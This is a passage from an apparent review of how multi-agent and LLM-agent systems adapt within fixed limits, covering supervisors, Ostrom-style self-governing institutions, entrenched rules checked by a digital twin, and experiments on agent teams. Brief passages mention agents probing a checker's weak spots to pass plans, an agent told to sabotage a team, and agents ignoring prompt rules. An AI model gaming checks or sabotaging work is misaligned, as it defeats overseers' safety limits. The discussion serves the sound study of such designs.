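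- The constraints are complete, so that agents behave correctly in every state that INV allows. Engineers can test this to some extent, because a missing constraint may make the proof about the agents fail. But they can't prove that the safety property itself includes everything people care about.
- The observer detects violations. If a sensor reports that a broken drill works, INV appears to be true and no repair starts.
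- The agents do what the proof says they do. An agent from an unknown developer might ignore the order to stop.
- Nothing outside the system breaks the safety property directly. A supervisor for ten heaters cannot keep the supply within 60 kW if somebody plugs an eleventh heater into it.
- A valid configuration exists and the search finds it. Recovery depends on this but safety does not, provided that the holding state is safe.

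Detection also takes time, and how much this matters depends on the fault. A robot with a broken drill does no harm in the second before the observer notices, since it can't drill. But seven heaters at full power exceed the limit as soon as the seventh comes on, before the observer can notice.

### If the supervisor is a bottleneck

A central supervisor brings back the weakness that local rules were meant to remove. Nafz and colleagues concede in the 2011 chapter that it is both a bottleneck and a single point of failure. If it crashes during a repair, agents that need its permission to resume will wait forever. They may be safe, but they will do no useful work.

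They respond by spreading the supervisor's role across the agents. Each agent monitors the constraints that concern it, and when one fails, it gathers a temporary coalition just large enough to make the repair. In their example, agents pass workpieces along a line, where agent 2 does job N, agent 3 does job M and agent 4 does job O. When agent 3 loses the ability to do M, it doesn't know which other agents can do it, so it asks its neighbours. Agent 2 joins but can do only N and O. Agent 4 joins next and can do M, so agents 3 and 4 swap jobs. Workpieces must now go from agent 2 to agent 4, then back to agent 3 and on to agent 5, so agent 5 also joins to update where its work comes from. The coalition then dissolves. The rest of the line can keep working throughout the repair.

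An agent that breaks down completely cannot request help, so neighbouring agents exchange regular messages to show that they are still running. When an agent's messages stop, its neighbours on either side each start a coalition. The two coalitions merge when they meet and combine their information to work out which job the lost agent did.

This reply answers much of the objection, but repairs become larger and slower when the nearest spare ability is far away. Nafz and colleagues say that a repair inside a coalition provably restores the constraints for the whole system, provided no further faults occur outside it. Neighbours must also be able to check the constraints. An agent can check whether its own drill works, but a single room's meter can't show whether ten heaters together exceed 60 kW.

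Mixed designs may therefore be best. In *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, Tomforde, Kantert and Sick report that in their work on coordinating traffic signals, full self-organisation sometimes did not help and full central control was too slow.

### If the supervisor is wrong

A supervisor is another program that can fail. Nafz and colleagues (2013) themselves write that attempts to manage complexity often introduce a lot of it. *A Quantification Approach for Transferability in Lifelike Computing Systems* (2023) similarly notes that somebody has to develop, monitor and control the self-adaptive functions.

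Result checking works well against one kind of error, a bad choice of configuration. Engineers can verify a short checking program instead of having to trust a complicated search algorithm. It does not protect against faulty sensors or a badly written INV, because the checker uses the same data and constraints as the rest of the supervisor. If the designer left the carts' routes out of INV, the checker will approve an assignment that sends workpieces to the wrong robot.

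A supervisor can also intervene too often. Tomforde and Goller (2020), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt*, argue that too much adaptation conflicts with stability and with users' acceptance of the system, and that the amount a system tolerates should depend on the situation. A supervisor could switch between valid configurations every minute without violating INV. In the 2013 chapter's production cell, a further rule prevents this by letting the supervisor change a robot's assignment only while a repair is under way. The virtual power plants have no such protection, since their supervisor revises the schedule whenever forecasts change.

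### A supervisor for the heaters

Watching the ten heaters' total draw is not enough to prevent an overload, because if five are running and two more start at once, the total jumps from 50 to 70 kW before a supervisor can react. Suppose the hardware lets each heater raise its power by at most 0.1 kW per second, so that the total rises by at most 1 kW per second. A supervisor that needs five seconds to detect a problem and cut the power can then let the rooms set their own power until the total reaches 55 kW. It then falls back on the fixed cap of 6 kW per room, which is a safe holding state, and looks for a better allocation. A checker adds up each proposed allocation and blocks any that exceeds 60 kW. If the supervisor fails, a switch in each room can apply the 6 kW limit as soon as the supervisor's signal stops, provided that this also happens within five seconds.

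## The case for agents that make their own rules under fixed higher rules

When power runs short, a supervisor decides how much each of the ten rooms gets. But the rooms may belong to people who disagree about what is fair and would rather settle it among themselves. Some researchers therefore let agents choose and amend their own working rules. Designers fix only a few higher rules, which limit the working rules agents may choose and specify how they may change them.

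The model comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water. These are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Game theory predicted that self-interested users would exhaust such a resource unless somebody privatised it or put it under central control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had avoided this by making their own rules, and listed eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

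| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for ten heaters |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list settles which rooms may use the supply |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Allotments shrink when the supply is short |
| Those affected help to choose the rules | Rooms vote on how to share the power |
| Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them | One room's agent reads the meters |
| Graduated sanctions | A first breach costs a little power, a fourth costs the room its place |
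| Fast, cheap ways to settle disputes | A room can appeal against a penalty |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The building's owner does not overrule the vote |
| Nested layers | Rooms share a floor's power, and floors share the building's |

The evidence for these principles comes from field studies. *Governing the Commons* inspired much later work, and *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) cites a comparison of more than 100 irrigation systems in rural Nepal, where self-governing systems were better able to respond to local conditions. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), institutions that fail tend to violate the principles. This correlation doesn't prove that adopting the principles would have saved a failed institution.

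Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules:

- operational-choice rules govern daily use, such as how much power each room gets;
- collective-choice rules govern how members set the operational rules, for instance by majority vote;
- constitutional-choice rules govern who may set the collective-choice rules, and how.

Members change the rules at one level while treating the rules above it as fixed. The higher rules can also change, but with more effort, so people can rely on them when making plans.

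### Ostrom's principles as logic

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses the first six principles as logical rules that a program can apply. Members of these institutions can change parts of the specification, whereas in the electronic institutions behind systems such as MASFIT, the specification stayed as the designer wrote it.

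Pitt and colleagues used the Event Calculus, a logic that takes a list of timed events and works out what is true after each one. Much of their rule set concerns institutional power, the ability to change something by an official act. In simplified notation, the rule for requesting resources is

can_demand(A) ← member(A) ∧ demanded(A) = 0 ∧ sanction(A) = 0.

An agent can make a valid demand if it is a member, has not already made one in this round, and is not under a sanction. Otherwise, its demand has no official effect, although the agent may still be physically able to take resources.

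Voting works the same way. Suppose an institution allocates resources by queue. At time 1 the *head*, an agent with special powers, opens a ballot on the method. Two members vote for rationing at times 2 and 3, and the head closes the ballot at time 4. Under the logic, the head must now declare that rationing has won, and the declaration at time 5 changes the method.

### How long the simulated institutions lasted

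Pitt and colleagues then tested the principles in a simulation with 100 members and 20 outsiders. The shared pool held up to 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps. Members asked for about 50 units each in most steps. They voted for a queue when the pool was more than about three-quarters full and for rationing otherwise. Half the outsiders stole from the pool. In some experiments, half the members also took up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% made honest mistakes.

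Each row below summarises 100 runs of up to 500 steps. The last column shows the total amount the agents took from the pool, out of a theoretical maximum of about 2,002 thousand units.

| Members | Principles in use | What happened | Units taken (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries | Every pool ran out around step 140 | 597 |
| | + allocation rules | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
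| | + voting | Every pool lasted | 1,993 |
| Half overdraw, some make mistakes | Boundaries, allocation rules, voting | Four-fifths ran out before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| | + monitoring | Very few ran out, but far more than 50 members were out | 1,000 |
| | + graduated sanctions | None ran out | 1,537 |
| | + appeals | Very few ran out, and more members stayed | 1,581 |

Graduated sanctions helped because honest mistakes no longer led straight to expulsion. A member went without resources for five steps after a first offence, ten after a second and fifteen after a third.

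Monitoring could do harm. Checking 10% of members in every step, at 50 units a check, used 500 units per step in a full institution, about an eighth of what the agents could have taken on average. When every member complied, this emptied the pool before step 150 in every run. When half of them overdrew and nobody made honest mistakes, the same monitoring reduced the share of failed runs from 100% to 30%. Members would therefore benefit from adjusting the monitoring rate as they learn about one another, but in these experiments they voted only on how to allocate the resource.

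Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions. That is too strong, since their compliant members did best without monitoring. The large gain from voting is hard to interpret, because members chose the allocation method in every step, while the outside authority they replaced chose only once every 50 steps. An outside program that updated just as often might have done equally well. The team also rewrote the logical rules in C++ for speed instead of running them directly. They defined no constitutional-choice rules, so the experiments cover only the lower two of Ostrom's levels.

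### A defined space of rule sets

Agents that can change any rule may adopt a rule set that no engineer has examined. Alexander Artikis, one of Pitt's co-authors, had proposed preventing this with dynamic specification, in which the designer marks some parameters of the rules as changeable and lists the values each can take. In an example from Pitt and colleagues, an institution has four permitted rule sets because it can admit members by qualification or at an official's discretion, and can exclude them by a vote or at an official's discretion.

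To change a parameter, agents pause their ordinary business and start a second procedure, such as a ballot. They can start a third procedure to change how the ballot works, and so on. At each step up, a transition rule fixes who may start the new procedure, who plays which role in it and which parameters it can alter. The designer can also assign a distance to each pair of rule sets, to represent the effort of moving between them, or make some rule sets unreachable.

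Suppose the ten rooms may choose among three ways of sharing power, three lengths of round and two voting thresholds. An engineer can check all 18 rule sets against the 60 kW limit before the system starts. Ten parameters with ten values each would give 10¹⁰ rule sets, too many to check one by one, so the engineer would need a proof that covers them all. The limit itself must stay fixed. Hübner and colleagues' reorganisation scheme had no such boundary between fixed and changeable rules.

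A list of permitted rule sets leaves out how the agents themselves adapt. Sanderson's *Adaptation strategies for self-organising electronic institutions* (2013) simulated cars that travelled down a motorway in groups and agreed on the values they needed to stay together. Each car also had its own adaptive model for safe driving. Both mechanisms worked in separate tests, but some combinations of the two helped the traffic and others harmed it.

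### Entrenched rules for buildings

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for the top level of rules, but it is a research agenda and reports no experiment or data. Ghoroghi expects buildings to contain many agents from different makers, acting for owners, tenants and grid companies whose interests conflict. Under the proposal, these agents could change ordinary rules, such as tariffs and comfortable temperature ranges, fairly easily. A few entrenched rules would bind every agent and be much harder to amend.

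To decide which rules to entrench, Ghoroghi adapts a criterion from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who wrote about constitutions in 1962. They weighed the harm people suffer from decisions made without their agreement against the cost of reaching agreement. Ghoroghi uses worst cases, because nobody can put reliable probabilities on energy prices or weather decades ahead. A designer should entrench a rule when

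worst harm to others if those present can amend it > worst cost of rigidity and delay.

A temperature range that tenants negotiate for themselves can remain an ordinary rule, which they can change. A limit that protects people who are absent from the negotiation, such as a future tenant who is vulnerable to heat, may belong among the fixed higher rules.

A digital twin, a computer model of the building that sensor data keeps up to date, would check every command before it reached the equipment. Ghoroghi gives the example of a summer afternoon in an office. At 13:20 the grid's agent offers to pay for a 120 kW cut in demand between 14:00 and 16:00, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. The ordinary upper temperature limit is 26°C, which the tenants' agent may relax to 27°C for a payment. The entrenched limit is 28°C. The twin's temperature forecasts have a 1.2°C margin of error, which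 it adds to the forecast when checking the entrenched limit but not the ordinary one.

| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Method | Chilled water 3°C warmer | Chilled water 2°C warmer, after cooling the rooms in advance |
| Forecast peak (limit 27°C) | 27.5°C | 26.7°C |
| Forecast peak plus margin (limit 28°C) | 28.7°C | 27.9°C |
| Result | Blocked | Accepted 47 seconds after the request |

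Ghoroghi grants that control engineers already have filters that do the physical part of this check. The twin also resembles the Augsburg group's result checker. Ghoroghi adds procedures that let the parties amend the ordinary rules, receive reasons for a refusal and appeal to human adjudicators.

Blocking a command does not guarantee that the room stays within its temperature limit. If the twin rejects a plan and the sun keeps shining, the room may still exceed 28°C. The building needs a certified fallback schedule for when a plan is rejected, and someone has to keep measuring the temperature after a plan is approved.

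The twin can also be wrong. Ghoroghi calls the 1.2°C margin illustrative and says real margins are often larger. With a margin of 1.5°C, the revised plan would reach 28.2°C and the twin would block it too. Mistaken refusals are harder to find than mistaken approvals, because a blocked plan never runs and so there are no room temperatures to check. Agents might learn where the model is weakest and submit plans that just pass, so Ghoroghi suggests limiting how often they can resubmit.

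### Ten rooms and one entrenched limit

For the heaters, any room could propose a list that allots each room between 0 and 10 kW for the next hour. If at least six rooms vote for the list, a program adds up the allotments. It sends the list to the rooms' power switches only if the total is 60 kW or less, and otherwise leaves the current list in force. A list that gave seven rooms 10 kW each would therefore fail even if all ten rooms voted for it. Within that limit, the rooms can change their allotments with the weather without anyone editing a file.

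Raising the 60 kW figure would require the consent of all ten rooms and the signature of an engineer who had inspected the supply. No agent could change the program that holds the figure.

This limit is easier to enforce than a limit on temperature. The switches control how much power the rooms draw, so the program only has to add up the power, whereas a room's temperature also depends on the weather. Voting on complete lists avoids another problem that Ghoroghi raises. If a checker approves requests one at a time, each approval uses some of the spare capacity, so agents gain by rushing to ask first.

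### Six rooms against four

The entrenched limit doesn't make the vote fair. Six of the ten rooms are a majority, so they could vote to take the whole supply every hour and leave the other four cold.

An entrenched minimum would prevent this. If every room in use is entitled to 3 kW, four outvoted rooms keep 12 kW between them, and each room in the majority can take at most 8 kW. A higher minimum protects the minority better but leaves less to vote on, and a minimum of 6 kW per room would use up the whole supply. The designer could instead require eight votes, but any three rooms could then block a change that the others needed.

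*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives some evidence of how LLM agents behave when they can make their own rules. Five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. They wrote laws as short computer programs, and a fixed validator tested each law before the agents voted on it. The validator rejected laws that created money or set catch limits low enough to force an agent into poverty, but it allowed laws that expelled members.

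The agents rarely used this power openly. They passed only 1.6% of the proposed laws whose preview named someone to be expelled. Rehm then took one expulsion law and varied what voters saw. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full code did not eliminate the difference, although most mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote. A majority may accept a harmful rule if the harm comes later and the victim is not named.

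In a separate test, telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points. This suggests that the fixed higher rules should guarantee a fair procedure as well as a minimum allotment. However, the requirement was a note in the prompt, so if agents learned to ignore it, a validator would have to enforce it.

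Concentrating power in one official is a related danger. In Pitt and colleagues' institution, the head calls votes, declares results, allocates resources, imposes sanctions and hears appeals against those sanctions. Pitt and colleagues assume in their experiments that the head does all this honestly. Heaters that vote would need a way to recount the votes, or a dishonest head could take control of the institution without a majority.

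### Emergencies and slow amendment

Entrenchment works by making change slow, which is a disadvantage in an emergency. If each of ten rooms independently has a 95% chance of answering and agreeing to a sensible amendment, all ten will do so only about 60% of the time. If a fault cuts the supply's safe capacity to 40 kW at six in the morning, the entrenched limit of 60 kW becomes dangerous, and one crashed agent is enough to prevent the rooms from lowering it.

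The designer can avoid part of this by entrenching a more general rule, that the total must stay within the supply's current safe capacity. An engineer or a sensor could then lower the capacity figure immediately, while raising it would still take the full procedure. The system's safety would then depend on the engineer or sensor supplying that figure.

Ordinary rules can also change too slowly, because voters reject changes they need. In Rehm's fishery, a run succeeded if the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, although this gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the rate rose only from 0 to 2.5%. Agents often proposed reducing the group and then voted the proposal down. All seven groups that first removed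 a member by round 2 avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

More runs succeeded when the group started with a shared treasury of 100 units (27.5%) than when one agent could enact laws without a vote (15%). In most of the successful treasury runs, all five members were still present. A battery that could cover a few bad hours might similarly make it easier for the heaters to agree.

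### Mistaken higher rules

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested what happens when fixed rules no longer suit the situation. Six LLM agents each received ten tokens a round and could put some or all of them into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool and divided it equally. A search program had found good rules for a multiplier of 1.5, chiefly that everyone should contribute all ten tokens and punish those who did not. If all six agents contribute everything, each gets back 15 tokens at that multiplier but only 7.5 at a multiplier of 0.75, where everyone would do better to keep the ten.

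The scores below combine productivity, survival and harm, and could not exceed about 0.60.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The fixed rules went from best to worst as the multiplier changed, while the agents' own rules beat having no rules at every multiplier. This supports keeping the entrenched layer small. "Contribute ten tokens" prescribes an action, and whether that action is a good one depends on the multiplier, which can change. A designer who followed Ghoroghi's criterion would probably not entrench such a rule.

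In 30 runs across three games, the voting agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although the search program had found this effective. They proposed milder measures, including a 5% penalty for low contributions, but these relied on voluntary compliance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search program and letting agents amend them, but they have not tested this.

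Two entrenched rules can conflict even when each is sensible. If a fault cuts the heaters' supply to 25 kW while all ten rooms are in use, no allotment can satisfy both the capacity limit and the guaranteed minimum of 3 kW per room, which totals 30 kW. Ghoroghi proposes explicitly ranking the rules for such cases but leaves open how to justify a ranking. For the heaters, the capacity limit should come first, because an overload could blow the main fuse and leave all ten rooms without heat.

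## Whether constraints cost performance

In Niranjani and colleagues' token game, the same fixed rules gave the best score at one multiplier and the worst at another. Researchers disagree about which result is more typical. Some hold that safety always lowers performance, because every constraint removes options the agents could have used. Others hold that constraints help agents coordinate and save them from searching through bad options.

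The first view is right about the best outcome available. If a rule shrinks the set of things a group can do from *S* to a smaller set *R* inside it, then

best outcome in *R* ≤ best outcome in *S*.

But agents don't always find the best outcome. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each moves to its own left or right at random. They pass if both go left or both go right, so they collide half the time. A keep-left rule leaves only one of the four combinations, and the robots always pass. The rule does harm only in unusual cases, such as when one robot's load sticks out on its right, so both would do better to keep right.

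A constraint can therefore lower the best possible result and still raise the usual one. Which effect is larger depends on the system, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Letting agents choose their own roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports the broadest recent experiment, with more than 25,000 task runs in 20,810 configurations. It covered eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented business problems at four levels of difficulty. The easiest included a security review of one software interface, and the hardest involved disputes between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief.

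Dochkina tried eight ways of coordinating the agents, called protocols, and gives detailed results for four:

- In *Coordinator*, one agent reads the task and assigns a role to each of the others, which then work in parallel.
- In *Sequential*, agents work one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of the agents before it, then picks its own role or sits the task out.
- In *Broadcast*, all agents announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements and then decide.
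- In *Shared*, all agents decide at once. They can look up who did what in earlier tasks, but not what the others are doing in this one.

A separate language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest levels. A later test used 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the second-hardest level.

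| Protocol | Who picks the roles | Pilot score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in turn | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after announcements | 0.510 | |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | 0.503 | |

Sequential's lead in the later test amounts to 14 marks out of 16 against about 12.3. It also beat Coordinator by about 12% with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). In a separate test on easy tasks, quality did not change significantly as self-organising groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. At 256, about 45% of agents chose to do nothing.

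Dochkina concludes that designers should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, and let them choose their own roles. But scores did not rise steadily with the agents' freedom. The Sequential protocol scored highest, although it imposes an order that agents cannot change. The Shared protocol, which leaves the most to the agents, came last, and the central coordinator outscored it by 27%.

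### Freedom or information

The protocols also differ in what agents can see. A Sequential agent reads what its predecessors have produced for the current task, while agents under a coordinator work in parallel from one agent's plan. Dochkina thinks this is why Sequential did best. If so, the experiment shows the value of good information at least as much as the value of free choice. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the fixed order and the access to earlier work but assigning the roles in advance.

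Dochkina's closest test of whether constraints reduce performance compares self-chosen with fixed roles in groups of eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with self-chosen roles (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers a capability threshold below which models do better with fixed roles.

This is weak evidence for a threshold. The gain is 0.3 marks out of 16 and the loss is 0.9, and Dochkina reports no significance test for either. Comparing two models also cannot establish where a threshold lies, or that capability explains the difference between them. GLM-5 did 12% better under Sequential, where it chose its own roles, than under Coordinator, even though it is supposedly too weak to choose them. Perhaps it could choose well after reading other agents' finished work.

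Another weakness is that no human marked any of the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may favour long answers, which could distort the comparison if some protocols produce longer answers than others, for example because their agents build on one another's work.

Sequential work is also slow. If each agent takes 30 seconds, 16 agents working in turn need eight minutes, while a coordinator followed by parallel work needs about one. Eight minutes may be acceptable for a business report, but it is too long for controlling ten heaters that can overload their supply in seconds.

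The most serious gap for bounded adaptation is that the quality scores don't measure whether agents respected any limits. Dochkina gives risk, meaning compliance failures and errors, a 15% weight in a combined score but reports no separate figures for it. A heating plan that kept every room comfortable by drawing 62 kW could score highly for completeness and coherence.

Assigning roles is also a different kind of constraint from a 60 kW limit, and a designer can drop one while keeping the other. Dochkina proposes a core of mission and values that only humans may change, with agents free to adjust how they coordinate, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

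### Other tests of fixed and free structure

Other recent experiments have found that performance can suffer both with constraints and without them. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams with no assigned roles. Four language models discussed a question for four rounds, and the majority's answer counted as the team's. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. Telling them which member was the expert did not close the gap, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

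The same habit protected the teams from sabotage. Performance hardly fell when Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to spoil the result. Requiring the team to adopt the expert's answer would have removed the accuracy gap, but it would also have let a saboteur in the expert's position decide every answer. Neither this study nor Kota and colleagues' work on self-organising links compares free teams with teams that had a good fixed structure.

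In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents twenty programming subtasks. They assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment and let agents choose them in another. Agents that chose their subtasks ran into conflicts and spent effort on communication. Assigning subtasks in advance avoids much of this, but a single slow agent can then hold up the whole team because no other agent will take over its work.

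The task itself limits what any structure can achieve. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can speed it up by at most

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. An experimenter who used only the second kind of task might conclude that organisation hardly matters.

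*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) came closer to changing one constraint at a time. Its teams wrote business reports on 43 laptops. Every team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could only comment in the flat version, but in the hierarchical version could reject work and require an agent to revise it, up to twice per report.

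This authority increased the use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 51.5% and brought no improvement. A panel of model judges rated the hierarchical teams' reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72. The hierarchical writer's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer usually kept most of the text and added hedges such as "may" and "could".

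The difference in usefulness is small, and the judges often disagreed about individual reports. Two human raters preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 non-tied choices, which is close to chance. The hierarchical manager also read all the work so far, while the flat team's manager read only the latest piece, so authority was not quite the only difference. Because even the flat team had fixed roles in a fixed order, the study tests the effect of the power to demand revisions but not self-organisation.

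Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager's authority helps when the manager can check the work and hurts when the manager can only give an opinion. There was little to check in their reports, because 85 of the 86 stated every listed specification correctly. They note that one earlier study found hierarchies better on questions with short, checkable answers, and another found flat teams better on common-sense and social reasoning. Their explanation fits both results, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, a program that blocks any heating plan over 60 kW should reduce performance less than a supervisor that sends back plans based on its own opinion.

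Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, and teams whose agents exchanged information as equals did 9.2% better on web browsing. On a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

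Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally coordinated teams, because the coordinator could catch errors before combining the agents' work. This benefit would be easy to miss in a test that recorded only the average quality of the final answers.

The best structure can also depend on the model. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the working procedure fixed and varied which agent was accountable for the result. The best choice for one family of models was not the best for another. Their samples were small, but the finding is a reason to be wary of general advice based on one model.

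Older research on agents that learn by trial and error found clearer benefits from structure. Learning is hard in a group because each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and they are all changing at once. In 2009 Chongjie Zhang, Sherief Abdallah and Victor Lesser addressed this with hierarchical organisational control. *Self-organization for coordinating decentralized reinforcement learning*, their follow-up paper, reports that this control made learning faster and better, and more likely to settle. In the follow-up, the agents formed the hierarchy themselves by negotiation, so the structure that constrained them was itself self-organised. The size of the benefit may not carry over to LLM agents, which arrive already trained.

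### A peak at intermediate constraint

Both sides could be right at different strengths of constraint. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, propose that tightening very loose constraints makes a system easier to control, more repeatable and more adaptable, but that tightening them past some point makes it less adaptable. They also propose that designers should stop tightening near the weakest constraint that gives them the control they need.

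Li and colleagues open with the example of a drone swarm that meets a fallen tree. With the strictest settings for staying in bounds and avoiding obstacles, all the drones swerve together, start to oscillate and fail to cover the area. With constraints about 40% weaker, they scatter and regroup within three seconds. Li and colleagues state that the example is an illustration inspired by published work, not a flight test, so the 40% and the three seconds are not measurements.

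Their mathematical model uses a constraint strength λ, from 0 for none to 1 for the strictest setting. Control, κ, is the probability that the system stays within its target throughout a run. Repeatability, ρ, measures how alike separate runs are, and *A* is adaptability. They assume that

κ = 1 − e^(−aλ),  ρ = 1 − e^(−bλ),  A = e^(−cλ),

where *a*, *b* and *c* set how quickly each quantity responds. They then combine the three into an overall score *J*. If all three count equally, *J* is the cube root of κρA. With the invented values *a* = *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the model gives:

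| Constraint λ | Control κ (and repeatability ρ) | Adaptability A | Overall score J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The overall score *J* peaks at about 0.65, but adaptability *A* falls from the start. This conflicts with the hypothesis that adaptability rises at first. The peak in *J* is not evidence that real systems have an ideal constraint strength, because the formulas guarantee a peak. *J* is zero without constraints, because κ is then zero, and it must eventually fall as *A* shrinks.

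The model is more useful for showing when a requirement forces the designer to give up adaptability for control. With the same values, keeping the system within its target in 80% of runs takes a constraint strength of 0.54, which is below the peak. Requiring 90% takes 0.77, which is past the peak and so reduces adaptability. A limit that must never fail needs κ = 1, which the formula doesn't reach at any constraint strength. Li and colleagues recommend securing hard limits by formal proof first, and using measurements like these for softer constraints.

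The pilot tested none of the hypotheses, as the researchers say. In one simulation, 30 agents covered an area, and the measurements barely changed with the strength of the constraint. In another, 40 agents foraged, and control and repeatability seemed to drop at a constraint strength of about 0.36. Both rise in the model, but the pilot had too few runs to show whether the drop was real.

They cite a 2019 experiment by Hunt, Jones and Hauert as independent support. In it, robots using a simple trail-based strategy did worse than robots wandering at random once the swarm became crowded. However, the experiment varied crowding, not how strict a rule was. It is plausible that performance peaks at an intermediate level of constraint, since the keep-left rule helps robots and a stricter timetable might hinder them, but nobody has yet shown such a peak by varying a single constraint.

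### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would vary the strength of one constraint and keep everything else the same, including the models, tasks and information each agent sees. At each strength, it would measure performance, recovery after a shock, and violations. Schmeck's degree of autonomy could describe how much control each setting leaves to the agents.

For the ten heaters, the constraint could be a cap on each room's power. The agents would share the supply freely below the cap, and in simulation they could exceed 60 kW without blowing a real fuse.

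| Cap per room | Most that three rooms can draw | Most that ten rooms can draw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 kW | 18 kW | 60 kW |
| 7 kW | 21 kW | 70 kW |
| 8 kW | 24 kW | 80 kW |
| 9 kW | 27 kW | 90 kW |
| 10 kW | 30 kW | 100 kW |

The experimenter would measure performance by how close the rooms in use stay to their chosen temperatures. To measure recovery, the experimenter could crash one room's agent or suddenly change which rooms are in use, then time how long the other agents take to restore the earlier level of comfort. Dochkina ran similar shock tests on groups of 32 agents, removing some or replacing the model behind a quarter of them, and quality recovered within one round. But those groups used coordination schemes other than the four protocols above, and the tests did not vary the strength of one constraint.

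The experimenter would measure violations by recording how often the total exceeds 60 kW, by how much and for how long. These figures should stay separate from the comfort score, because in a combined score a few warm rooms could offset an overload.

Rare violations take many runs to find. If none occurs in *M* independent runs, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*M*. Li and colleagues plan 1,000 runs at each of 20 strengths, which could rule out rates above 0.3%. If each run represents one morning, a rate of 0.3% is still about one overload a year. For safety-critical systems they recommend at least 10,000 runs, which would lower the bound to 0.03%.

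The experimenter would also have to repeat the series for each kind of constraint. Sleight and Durfee, in *A Decision-Theoretic Characterization of Organizational Influences*, show that an organisation can influence an agent's decisions in several ways, which correspond to different older ideas of organisational control. With the heaters, a designer might cap each room, charge for power or limit only the total. Even if a 6 kW cap per room greatly reduced performance, a limit on the total might barely reduce it, because it would not restrict three rooms while the other seven are off.

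## Whether written rules hold agents that learn

A limit on the heaters' total power may reduce performance only slightly, but it works only if the agents follow it. Classic organisational models generally assumed that agents could read and follow a specification, although electronic institutions also blocked invalid messages from agents that did not follow it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe the older kind of agent as running on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer wrote explicitly. A developer could add a rule to the agent's store of facts, and the agent would reason with it from then on.

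LLM agents have no such store. As Bădică and colleagues explain, a rule in the prompt affects only the current session, and retraining the model to include it is costly and changes the model in other ways. Agents that learn by trial and error don't read rules. They repeat actions that have been rewarded, so a norm affects them only if it changes what they can do or the rewards they receive.

### Roles as masks and penalties

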